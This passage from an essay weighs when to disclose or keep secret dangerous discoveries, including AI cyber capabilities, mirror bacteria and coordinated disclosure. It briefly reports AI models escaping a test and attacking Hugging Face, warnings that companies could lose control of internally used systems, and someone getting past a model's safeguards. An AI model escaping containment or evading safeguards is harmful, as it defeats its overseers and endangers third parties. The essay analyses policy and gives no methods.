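The British case is weaker than it looks. GCHQ hid its role for 24 years, but the ideas stayed secret for only a few, because academics published the same ones in 1976 and 1977. Both cases also date from a time when very few people outside governments studied codes. The contestants in ECDSA.Fail used ordinary AI agents to test and refine hundreds of changes in a few months. Long and colleagues caution that their record cannot show how much of the progress came from the agents. Even so, it would be risky to assume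 that a secret discovered today will last as long as one from 1974.

### Silence as a signal

Saying nothing can also give a secret away. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Soviet spies had already obtained British plans, so the program did not depend on his letter.

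Omissions in a published document can be just as revealing. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project with sensitive parts left out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's view that the document hinted "by omission" at approaches that probably would not work. In Gordin's account, the general who approved the release worried about technical secrets. His critics worried that a broad outline would save the Soviets time, and Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong.

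Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire for this reason, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. How much an observer can learn from silence depends on how unusual it is. Suppose a laboratory makes a sensitive discovery in one quarter out of ten, and always stops publishing when it does. If it otherwise skips only 5% of quarters, the chance that a silent quarter hides a discovery is

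0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If it skips half of its ordinary quarters anyway, the chance falls to 18%. So a developer that has always announced its models' abilities in detail can't suddenly stop without telling its rivals something. Routinely delaying some harmless results as well would be safer.

An organization's actions can reveal a secret even when its publications do not. Ivezic points out that Google announced its 2029 deadline before it published the estimates that explained the hurry. Similarly, a company that suddenly replaces one encryption scheme throughout its products may show attackers which scheme it distrusts.

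### Secrets at AI companies

AI companies struggle to keep even the existence of a capability secret. On November 24, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. The sources described the danger in broad terms and did not explain how to build such a model. So the article resembled a claim that such models exist, one the companies had not chosen to make.

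A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of talking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives six months is about 55% if 20 people know it, but only 0.2% if 200 do. The chance of talking also depends on the secret. Employees who think a model is dangerous may feel obliged to warn the public, so an alarming capability is probably harder to keep quiet than a commercial one. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the American atomic bomb project, also acted on conscience when he volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union, because he thought it ought to know about the bomb.

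Methods also become public. At least a day before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported on a technique that improved the model but made it reveal less of its reasoning. A commentator's blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*, identified it as recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. If the post is right about the technique's age, a rival that learned the name could start from published research, much as Schrottenloher did. The rival would still have to make the technique work in a very large model, which could take considerable time and computing power.

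Theft is another risk. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that a leak involving Claude Mythos showed Anthropic's security was not good enough to safeguard dangerous capabilities.

Even perfect security can't stop a company's rivals from making the same discovery. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and five months later OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The two companies also found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, a case of multiple discovery. A developer should therefore expect a secret about its best model's capabilities to last months before its closest rivals discover it themselves.

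Secrecy may last longer against criminals, who cannot train such models and have to wait until somebody releases or loses one. If the purpose of secrecy is to prevent misuse, it still works when two careful companies know about a flaw but no attacker does.

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026, they gave outsiders less to work with than Google had, because they didn't name an algorithm or publish the computing resources an attack would need. But Google's attack needs a machine that does not exist, while anyone who rediscovers a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit could use it at once. If the new weaknesses are of that kind, keeping them secret for only two months would be a much more serious failure than it was for Google.

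### A checklist for estimating how long a secret has

1. **What exactly is secret?** The existence of a capability, its target, its cost and its method can each come out at a different time. Existence usually comes out first, so a plan should not depend on hiding it for long.
2. **What has the developer already published?** It can give the planned announcement and its old papers to a capable outsider under a confidentiality agreement, along with the best public AI models, and see how far they get in two weeks. If they succeed, the secret is unlikely to last. If they fail, a larger crowd with more time may still succeed.
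3. **Who else is close?** Recent papers, hiring and rivals' models give some indication. Another team that already works on the same problem may need only a few months, with or without an announcement.
4. **How many people would an announcement attract?** A hundred newcomers matter more in a field of fifty specialists than in one of fifty thousand.
5. **How many people know, and why might they talk?** The count should include contractors, officials and outside testers as well as employees.
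6. **Would silence look unusual?** A missing section in a regular safety report can tell readers where to look.
7. **How would the developer learn that the secret was out?** Academics publish their discoveries, but criminals and intelligence agencies do not. The absence of a public rediscovery is therefore weak evidence that the secret is safe.
8. **How long do defenders need?** Withholding the details can work if the repair is likely to come before the secret gets out. Otherwise the developer should prepare defenders for the day it does.

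## Counting what silence costs

Keeping a danger secret does harm even if the secret lasts, and most of the harm falls on people who don't know there is a secret. Defenders lose time they could have spent replacing weak systems or rehearsing a response. Governments lose the chance to act, and a developer that briefs only its own government leaves other countries as exposed as before. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that governments should place clearer obligations on AI developers so that their models do not accidentally harm critical infrastructure abroad (Fortune, 2026).

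When a company stays silent, outside researchers lose the chance to find its mistakes. Trail of Bits could find the bugs in Google's proof program only because Google had published it. The public also loses any say in whether the company should build the system.

### How much defenders need to gain

The search model used earlier can include defenders. Take a group that can examine 10 of the 200 avenues and has a 50% chance of carrying out an attack once it finds one that works. If everyone stays silent, its overall chance of success is about 4.9%. A bare existence claim that persuades it to examine 20 avenues raises this to about 9.5%. But defenders hear the claim too. If their preparations cut the group's chance of success by a share r, speaking is safer when

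9.5% × (1 − r) < 4.9%

which requires r to be more than about 49%. A vague warning will seldom help defenders that much.

Now suppose the group has better tools and can already examine 100 avenues. Its chance of success is about 38% if nobody issues the warning. If the claim leads it to examine all 200, the chance rises to 50%, and defenders need to cut that chance by only about 25% for the warning to be worthwhile. Against attackers who already know everything in the statement, any improvement in defense makes the warning worthwhile. Silence therefore tends to do more harm as attackers' tools improve, provided that defenders can make good use of a warning.

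### Openness about capabilities

A developer can give defenders and governments much of what they need without publishing its methods. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) separates openness about science and source code from openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can currently do and when further advances are likely.

He worried mainly that sharing science and code would put more developers close to the front. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of work after the AI is finished. A developer with a long lead can take those six months, but one in a close race might lose its lead to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if safety measures make the AI slower.

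Openness about capabilities mainly helps other people anticipate what is coming. Governments could see when and where they would need to intervene to keep control of advanced AI. Researchers could forecast the risks more accurately, so that money for solutions would go where it was most needed. Bostrom noted that these benefits do not require releasing technical details.

Bostrom also gave a reason to want outsiders' opinions on safety in particular. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its AI can do and much less about whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. A very conscientious developer might object that outsiders would be less careful than its own staff, but Bostrom answered in a footnote that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally safety-minded whether or not they are.

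He thought openness about capabilities might also intensify a race, as the 2013 model suggests, and might lead a government to take over the leading project, which could turn out well or badly. On balance he judged wider foresight to be probably good, but he called his conclusions tentative.

His distinction is also harder to apply than it looks. OpenAI's charts of o1's performance described a capability, but rivals could also learn from them which line of research was working. Describing what a model can do helps others foresee what is coming, and it carries less risk if the description leaves out what made the model better.

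### Why biologists went public about mirror bacteria

In 2024, some of the people in biosecurity who worry most about information hazards helped publicize the little-known danger of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

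A mirror bacterium could grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules to detect and fight bacteria, and so do the viruses that infect bacteria, so both might fail against it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

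Chemists had already raised the danger of mirror life in 1992, and a 2010 article in *Wired* mentioned it again, but these warnings had little effect on biologists. Some enthusiasts had even proposed mirror life as a safely contained system that would not interact with ordinary organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. The foundation awarded $4 million to one group that year. John Glass, who attended the meeting, recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was there.

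Ornes (2026) describes what happened next in MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity risks that included mirror life. Esvelt came to fear that a mirror organism could cause unstoppable infections, and that somebody could turn it into a weapon. In February 2022 he explained this over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one.

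By late 2023 the effort had become a formal investigation. Its organizers presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence and asked them to disprove it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, because the cells that detect invaders also use handed molecules. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, also became convinced.

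A private inquiry like this can test a claim only against the people its organizers think to ask. It was still a much harder test than most warnings get, because several of the experts would have had good reason to want the hypothesis to fail. Glass, for example, realized that his own 20 years of work might be contributing to a catastrophe.

In the second half of 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. That December, 38 scientists published the article in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report.

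### The reasons they gave

The scientists acknowledged in the technical report that releasing it would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. They thought publicity was necessary here partly because well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably create mirror bacteria. Researchers wanted to make them, and funders were paying for early work. Some of the most dangerous modifications would have innocent purposes, such as making the bacteria easier to grow in a laboratory.

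They also expected early publicity to make deliberate misuse harder. Creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialized supplies. Terrorists could not manage that alone, but they could benefit if legitimate scientists did most of the work. Misuse could remain difficult if researchers did not make certain key components and suppliers monitored certain materials, but waiting to publicize the danger would have allowed ordinary scientific progress to make it easier.

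People usually judge attention hazards by weighing what attackers learn against what defenders learn. In this case, the people most likely to create the danger do not want to cause harm and would probably stop if someone explained the problem, so warning them could prevent the danger altogether.

### What followed

The most important result came quickly. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, as far as their team knew. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay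 for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. A UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

Governments have been slower. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of a moratorium more than a year after the warning. Britain's public research funder had done no more than add mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Because legislation and treaties take so long, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommended pursuing them alongside faster measures. There may still be time for them, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) said in November that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

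Nobody can say yet whether the warning also gave someone a dangerous idea, since a group that took it up would keep quiet.

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argued that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. An early computer simulation suggested that few would work, so the question needs experiments. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, put mirror life at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond current science and objects to broad restrictions on early research.

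Their objections weaken the case for publishing, but less than one might expect. If mirror bacteria would be fairly harmless, a terrorist who pursued them because of the warning would waste years. The warning would instead hold back useful research. For example, Zhu wants to develop mirror versions of ribosomes, the cellular machinery that makes proteins, because they might produce drugs more efficiently, while others want to prohibit them as a step toward a living mirror cell. The harm to research could be substantial, but because the analysis is public, Perrin and Zhu can argue about it, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London can offer grants for experiments to settle parts of the question.

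### Which conditions hold for AI

The table sets out what made speaking right for mirror bacteria, and whether it would be true of a dangerous AI capability.

| Condition | Mirror bacteria | A dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning people will create the danger unless somebody warns them | Yes. Funders were already supporting early work | Often. Rivals are training similar models |
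| They can stop at little cost | Mostly. Chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways | Seldom. Customers may be paying for the same ability |
| Nobody can act on the warning soon | Yes. The scientists expected at least a decade | Often not. Rivals may need only months |
| Early action can keep the barriers high | Yes. Funders can refuse support and suppliers can monitor materials | Partly. Training takes enormous computing power, but using a finished model takes far less |
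| There is time to test the claim privately | Yes. The inquiry took nearly three years | Only briefly |

The last condition shows how much the timescales differ. Esvelt's dinner with Relman took place 34 months before the article came out. If mirror life was still at least ten years away when the article appeared, the group used about a fifth of the available time to check its claim. A developer with a lead of about five months, like Mythos Preview's, would have only about a month for checking if it used the same share.

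The biologists also spoke before anyone could make the organism, while a developer that announces a capability usually already has it, so its warning can only help people prepare or persuade other developers to hold back. Those developers have much stronger commercial reasons to continue than the biologists did.

So the success with mirror bacteria is weak evidence that a public warning would restrain rival AI companies. It is better evidence for telling people who can prepare. If rivals will have the same capability in five months, silence can delay them by five months at most, and defenders who aren't told lose those five months of preparation.

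### What secrecy has cost biosecurity

Open Philanthropy supported the mirror-life work even though people in biosecurity considered its staff unusually cautious about information hazards. Some of those people, particularly within effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), have described the downsides of such caution for their field.

Senior researchers disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they often can't explain a newcomer's mistake without repeating the sensitive information. Newcomers therefore learn to defer without knowing the reasons. Many settle on the few ideas that everyone considers safe to discuss, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Even comparing the risks from pandemics and AI is awkward, because it means discussing how a pandemic could kill nearly everyone.

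Claims about what to do are also hard to test. For example, some people want governments to stockpile powered respirators for a catastrophic pandemic. Enough for 1% of the world's population would cost

80 million × $500 = $40 billion

and the respirators last about five years, so keeping the stockpile up would cost around $8 billion a year. To justify that, advocates would have to explain which pathogens could cause such a disaster and why ordinary masks would not be enough. These are the details that caution about information hazards discourages them from giving. Policymakers who hear only the conclusion may reasonably become suspicious.

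Secrecy about hazards is only one cause of the biosecurity field's opacity. Someone who ran a grant program in the field replied that much of the opacity came from the time it takes to write things up, relations with donors and concern about public image, all of which would be easier to fix. Mirror bacteria have helped a little by giving people a worst case they can discuss in detail, though critics pointed out that the field already had some public examples, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

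### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, went further in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, arguing that secrecy eventually weakens whoever practices it, even in a contest with an enemy. Outside experts cannot point out the flaws in a secret project, and insiders who suspect a flaw cannot call on outsiders for support. Managers then tend to settle technical disputes by rank and politics. Secrecy also hides waste and failure from anyone who might punish them, so bad habits grow and spread to the organization's next project.

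Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. A group that has just left an open scientific community still has its habits of criticism, and an emergency discourages people from abusing secrecy to advance their own careers. That would explain the success of the American atomic bomb project. Early successes like this would also make secrecy look better than it is, because its damage builds up slowly.

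His critics reply that he gave few examples. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing. The National Security Agency and large defense contractors have worked in secret for decades, and their work in the 1980s was not obviously worse than in the 1950s. Secrecy surely has some drawbacks, but he needed to show that they keep growing. If they stay roughly constant, secrecy could still be worthwhile for information that is dangerous enough.

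Neither side has good evidence, because secret organizations also hide their failures and nobody knows how they would have performed in the open. The disagreement matters for AI companies because many of their researchers came from a field that published freely. If Kantrowitz was right, those companies may still be benefiting from that field's habits, so a few good years under secrecy would not show that secrecy is harmless.

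His argument applies more to hiding whole projects than to withholding a single sensitive detail. He defined openness as public access to the information people need for public decisions. A country can decide whether to regulate a code-breaking model without knowing how the model breaks codes, but it has to know that such a model exists.

### Systems that outsiders do not know exist

AI companies can use a powerful system for months before outsiders learn about it. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) described this private development as a serious threat to society. Bengio (2025) called transparency and effective public oversight essential in a post about the article. Stix and other colleagues had argued this more fully that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that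 build them, where a company could lose control of a system or use one to gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. They recommended giving governments selected information instead of publishing everything.

Internal use also removes a common way of discovering problems. When a company releases a model, users find faults and complain, and the company often improves the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only by staff produces no such public signals, and that most legal duties begin only at release.

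Events in 2026 supported part of this argument. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems in July, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models, including an unreleased one, had escaped from a test and carried it out. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had a model more powerful than Astra when it announced that the model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The public learned of the model through an achievement that OpenAI wanted to celebrate.

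Disclosing more carries risks. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that adversaries badly want to steal unreleased models, and argues that greater transparency has to come with protection against theft. A detailed list of what a secret model can do could help a spy decide which company to target. But every major model spends months inside the company before release, so spies and rivals already assume that the leading developers have something better than their public products, and confirming this would tell them very little.

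Attention hazards also matter less when the danger comes from the developer's own system. A model that escapes from a test can attack someone even if nobody has announced that it exists, and its targets have to defend themselves whether or not they were told.

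## Choosing how much to say, and to whom

A developer can share different amounts of detail with different people. The maintainers of a faulty program need technical details that would be dangerous to publish widely, while an official planning next year's budget may only need to know that a capability exists. The table lists five options, from least to most open.

| Option | What attackers learn | What rival developers learn | What defenders learn |
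|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Nothing, unless the silence looks unusual | Nothing, unless the silence looks unusual | Nothing |
| Tell a government or the affected defenders in confidence | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it | As much as they need, if they are on the list |
| Report only that a model passed a danger threshold | That AI can now do roughly this kind of harm | That this level is within reach | That they should prepare, though perhaps not for what |
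| Announce the capability but withhold the method and the model | What is possible, and perhaps where to look | Which line of work is paying off, and how far behind they are | What to prepare for, but not how to repair it |
| Publish in full | The method | The method | Everything, including whether the claim is true |

A developer can move down this table but not back up, so when in doubt it makes sense to start with a small audience, provided somebody sets a date for deciding whether to widen it.

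Staying silent about a danger leaves defenders to start from nothing if an employee leaks it or somebody else discovers it. A confidential briefing prepares only the people who receive it, and each extra recipient may leak the secret or act on it too soon. Close to 100 vendors eventually knew about the PHP flaws in advance, and one released its fix hours early.

A government that receives a confidential report may also respond in ways the developer did not expect. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards,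 and it considered the finding minor. If that is right, one private report led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a product. Other developers could conclude that telling officials less is safer.

Publishing in full gives outsiders the best chance of finding mistakes, but it can't be undone. It works best when a fix is already available, or when the danger can only be prevented if nearly everyone in a field knows about it, as with mirror bacteria.

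### Telling a coordinator first

Software security has a routine for moving from a private warning to a public one. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainers, gives them time to repair it (usually 90 days), and then publishes. The deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry.

A 2024 proposal for the United States would adapt this routine to AI through a four-step process called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability, such as finding software flaws, could do serious harm but may also help defenders.

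1. **A finder discovers the capability.** The finder could be the developer's own testing team, an outside researcher or a government evaluator.
2. **The finder reports it to a coordinator.** A single government office would receive all the reports. The law would require some of them, and others would be voluntary.
3. **The coordinator sorts the reports.** It would pass the important ones to the agencies responsible for that type of danger, using agreed terms for how urgent each one is.
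4. **Defenders respond.** A lead agency would bring together a working group for each type of danger. Agencies could secure weak points, AI companies could restrict the model or develop countermeasures, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten their security.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. For example, if a developer discovered before release that its model was good at breaking into industrial systems, the government could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in power stations.

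A single reporting office would help companies that discover a biological danger but don't know which of many agencies to call. But the definition of a reportable capability is vague. Companies might report everything if they fear being sued for staying silent, or as little as possible if they lack legal protection. The office would also be a target for foreign spies because it would hold a list of the most dangerous things AI can do.

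Secrecy about a software flaw has no further purpose once the maintainer announces a fix. The comparison with software fails here, because nobody can announce a fix for a model's general ability to find flaws. A coordinator would therefore need some other reason to end the secrecy, such as a review date set in advance.

Only parts of such a system exist. The proposal built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. In May 2026, the White House was still discussing how the federal government should be involved in releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

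The December 2026 cryptography case followed the proposed order fairly closely, since the two developers went to the government before the public heard anything. But three federal bodies shared the announcement, and no single office seems to have been in charge.

### Reporting only that a model passed a threshold

The coordinator can only pass on what testers find. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers test weaker models before a large training run, then test the new model at regular intervals during training and again before and after release. The developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would take part.

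They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals itself. Extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would then give outsiders information to help them reduce the risk.

Detailed test results can create an attention hazard, because attackers can see what a model does well and rivals can see how far ahead it is. A developer can limit this hazard by reporting only whether the model passed a set threshold.

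Results from spring 2026 show what a threshold would hide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, Axios reported. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview. If the institute had reported only whether a model could finish the attack at least once, both would have passed. Rivals would then have had no ranking to encourage them to catch up, and defenders would have lost very little information, since a difference of one attempt in ten could easily be chance.

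A higher threshold reveals less but gives a later warning. If the institute had required five successes in ten, neither model would have passed, and defenders would have heard nothing until a stronger model arrived. A developer could reduce this problem by using two thresholds, a low one for confidential reports to defenders and a high one for public reports.

OpenAI already reports in a similar way. It classified GPT-5.4 as having "high" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Outsiders learn from the label that the model passed a threshold set by OpenAI, so the label's value depends on whether they know what the threshold means and trust the company's tests.

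### How Anthropic handled Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's existence was already public when Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. Fortune had published a story about it less than two weeks earlier, according to SecurityWeek.

Anthropic then disclosed far more than it had to. It published a 244-page model card, a technical description of the model's abilities and safety. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before done this for a model it was not selling. It withheld the model from general release, along with the details of unrepaired flaws. OpenAI had also announced a model while withholding it, with GPT-2 in 2019, but Anthropic gave selected defenders access from the first day.

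Anthropic also limited how long it would keep the details secret. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the document behind each cryptographic hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

The group with access grew over six months, as the table shows. The later rows concern successors to Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
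| April 7 | Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations, based in more than 15 countries |
| August 21 | Security teams using Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code (Mythos 5) |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access (Mythos 5.1) |

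Anthropic offered the first group up to $100 million worth of free use. By May 22, the group and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But finding flaws was much faster than repairing them. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

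Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Many of the reports were recent, so the 14% would have risen later. Still, confidential reports protect users only as quickly as defenders can act on them, so a developer with a thousand findings should ask how many the recipients can handle each week.

### How critics and rivals responded

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie credited Anthropic with trying to act responsibly. But they objected that the public had seen only the model's successes and could not tell how often it raised false alarms. They also objected to one company deciding whose systems to defend first. Large technology companies could fix their software early, while the makers of medical devices and of the software regional banks use had to wait.

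Anthropic's later actions partly answered both objections. In May it reported that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. They found 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. In the method described in April, the model screened its own reports first, so its unfiltered output may contain more false alarms. The organizations that joined in June included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

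In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. This was one of the most widely repeated figures, but another critique, *Against credulous AI hype*, objected that the test used an imitation of Firefox without critical parts of its defenses. The comparison still shows a large improvement from one model to the next, but it does not show how much danger Firefox users were in. Anthropic could have made the announcement less alarming but just as useful to defenders by putting that limitation next to the figure.

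The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that smaller models that anyone can use found many of the bugs Anthropic had showcased for Mythos Preview. The researchers who ran the smaller models already knew there were bugs to find, and they left open whether Mythos Preview was better at turning bugs into working attacks. The result weakens the argument for withholding the model, since attackers had substitutes. It also suggests that the announcement carried some risk, because a published success can show people with ordinary tools which kinds of bug to look for.

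Within a week, OpenAI responded with *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, and expanded its access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

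OpenAI's program began in February, before the announcement, though the announcement may have affected when OpenAI expanded it. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on the British test within about a month, probably too soon for OpenAI to have developed it in response. Anthropic's lead on this skill was much shorter than the five months that passed before OpenAI announced that it had surpassed Anthropic's best models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months.

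The two companies disagreed mainly about how long the list of trusted defenders should be. If each user has a 0.1% chance of being an attacker or of losing their account to one, the chance that at least one attacker gets in is about 5% with 50 users and over 99% with 5,000. A short list can keep attackers out, but it leaves most defenders without the tool. A developer with a long list has to assume that some attackers will get in, and has to watch for them. OpenAI therefore warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it could not see.

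Anthropic's approach seems reasonable given what it knew. Its closest rival was about a month behind on this skill, and attackers already had weaker tools, so staying silent would have protected very little. The announcement also helped recruit defenders, and the private reports gave them details they could use. The main weakness was that outsiders had to take the more dramatic claims on trust for several weeks.

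### When several people can each decide to speak

A decision to stay silent works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it. Several companies may make the same discovery, and each has employees, contractors and testers who could reveal it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such situations lead to too many harmful disclosures even when everyone means well.

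Suppose five people know about a dangerous capability, and disclosing it would do more harm than good. Each of them judges the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly favoring disclosure. The chance that all five stay silent is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

so the chance that at least one discloses it is 41%. With 20 people it would be 88%. This is the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can act alone, the most optimistic judgment in the group decides.

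Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite risk, that a beneficial disclosure is blocked. Suppose disclosure would do more good than harm, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is also 41%.

The table compares five rules for the same group, assuming that each person is wrong 10% of the time in either direction.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful disclosure goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good one |
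|---|---|---|
| Anyone may disclose | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen person decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority does very well in both columns. Requiring four votes makes sense if a harmful disclosure would be much worse than delaying a good one, since a group that waits can still disclose later but cannot take a disclosure back.

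These figures depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same mistaken briefing, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will be little better than one person's judgment. A company can reduce this problem by having at least one voter study the evidence separately.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. That may settle the disagreement, but they may not know who else has made the discovery, and asking people could spread the secret.

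A person who cannot consult the others can be more cautious instead. Their decision to speak only makes a difference if everyone else stays silent, in which case they are probably the most optimistic person in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for in a model where each person's estimate of a disclosure's value is the true value plus a random error. If true values and errors vary equally widely, the only person able to disclose should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can disclose, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 0.54 times the standard deviation of the error. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

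People can also follow a rule without changing their minds about who is right. They can obey existing laws and professional customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how the vote would go and act on the result.

It is hard to say who should vote. Giving a vote only to those able to disclose the secret, the obvious choice, can bias the result, because employees who thought a project was too dangerous may have refused to join it and so never learned the secret. The people whom a disclosure would affect usually have no vote either. Bostrom and colleagues recognize both problems but do not resolve them.

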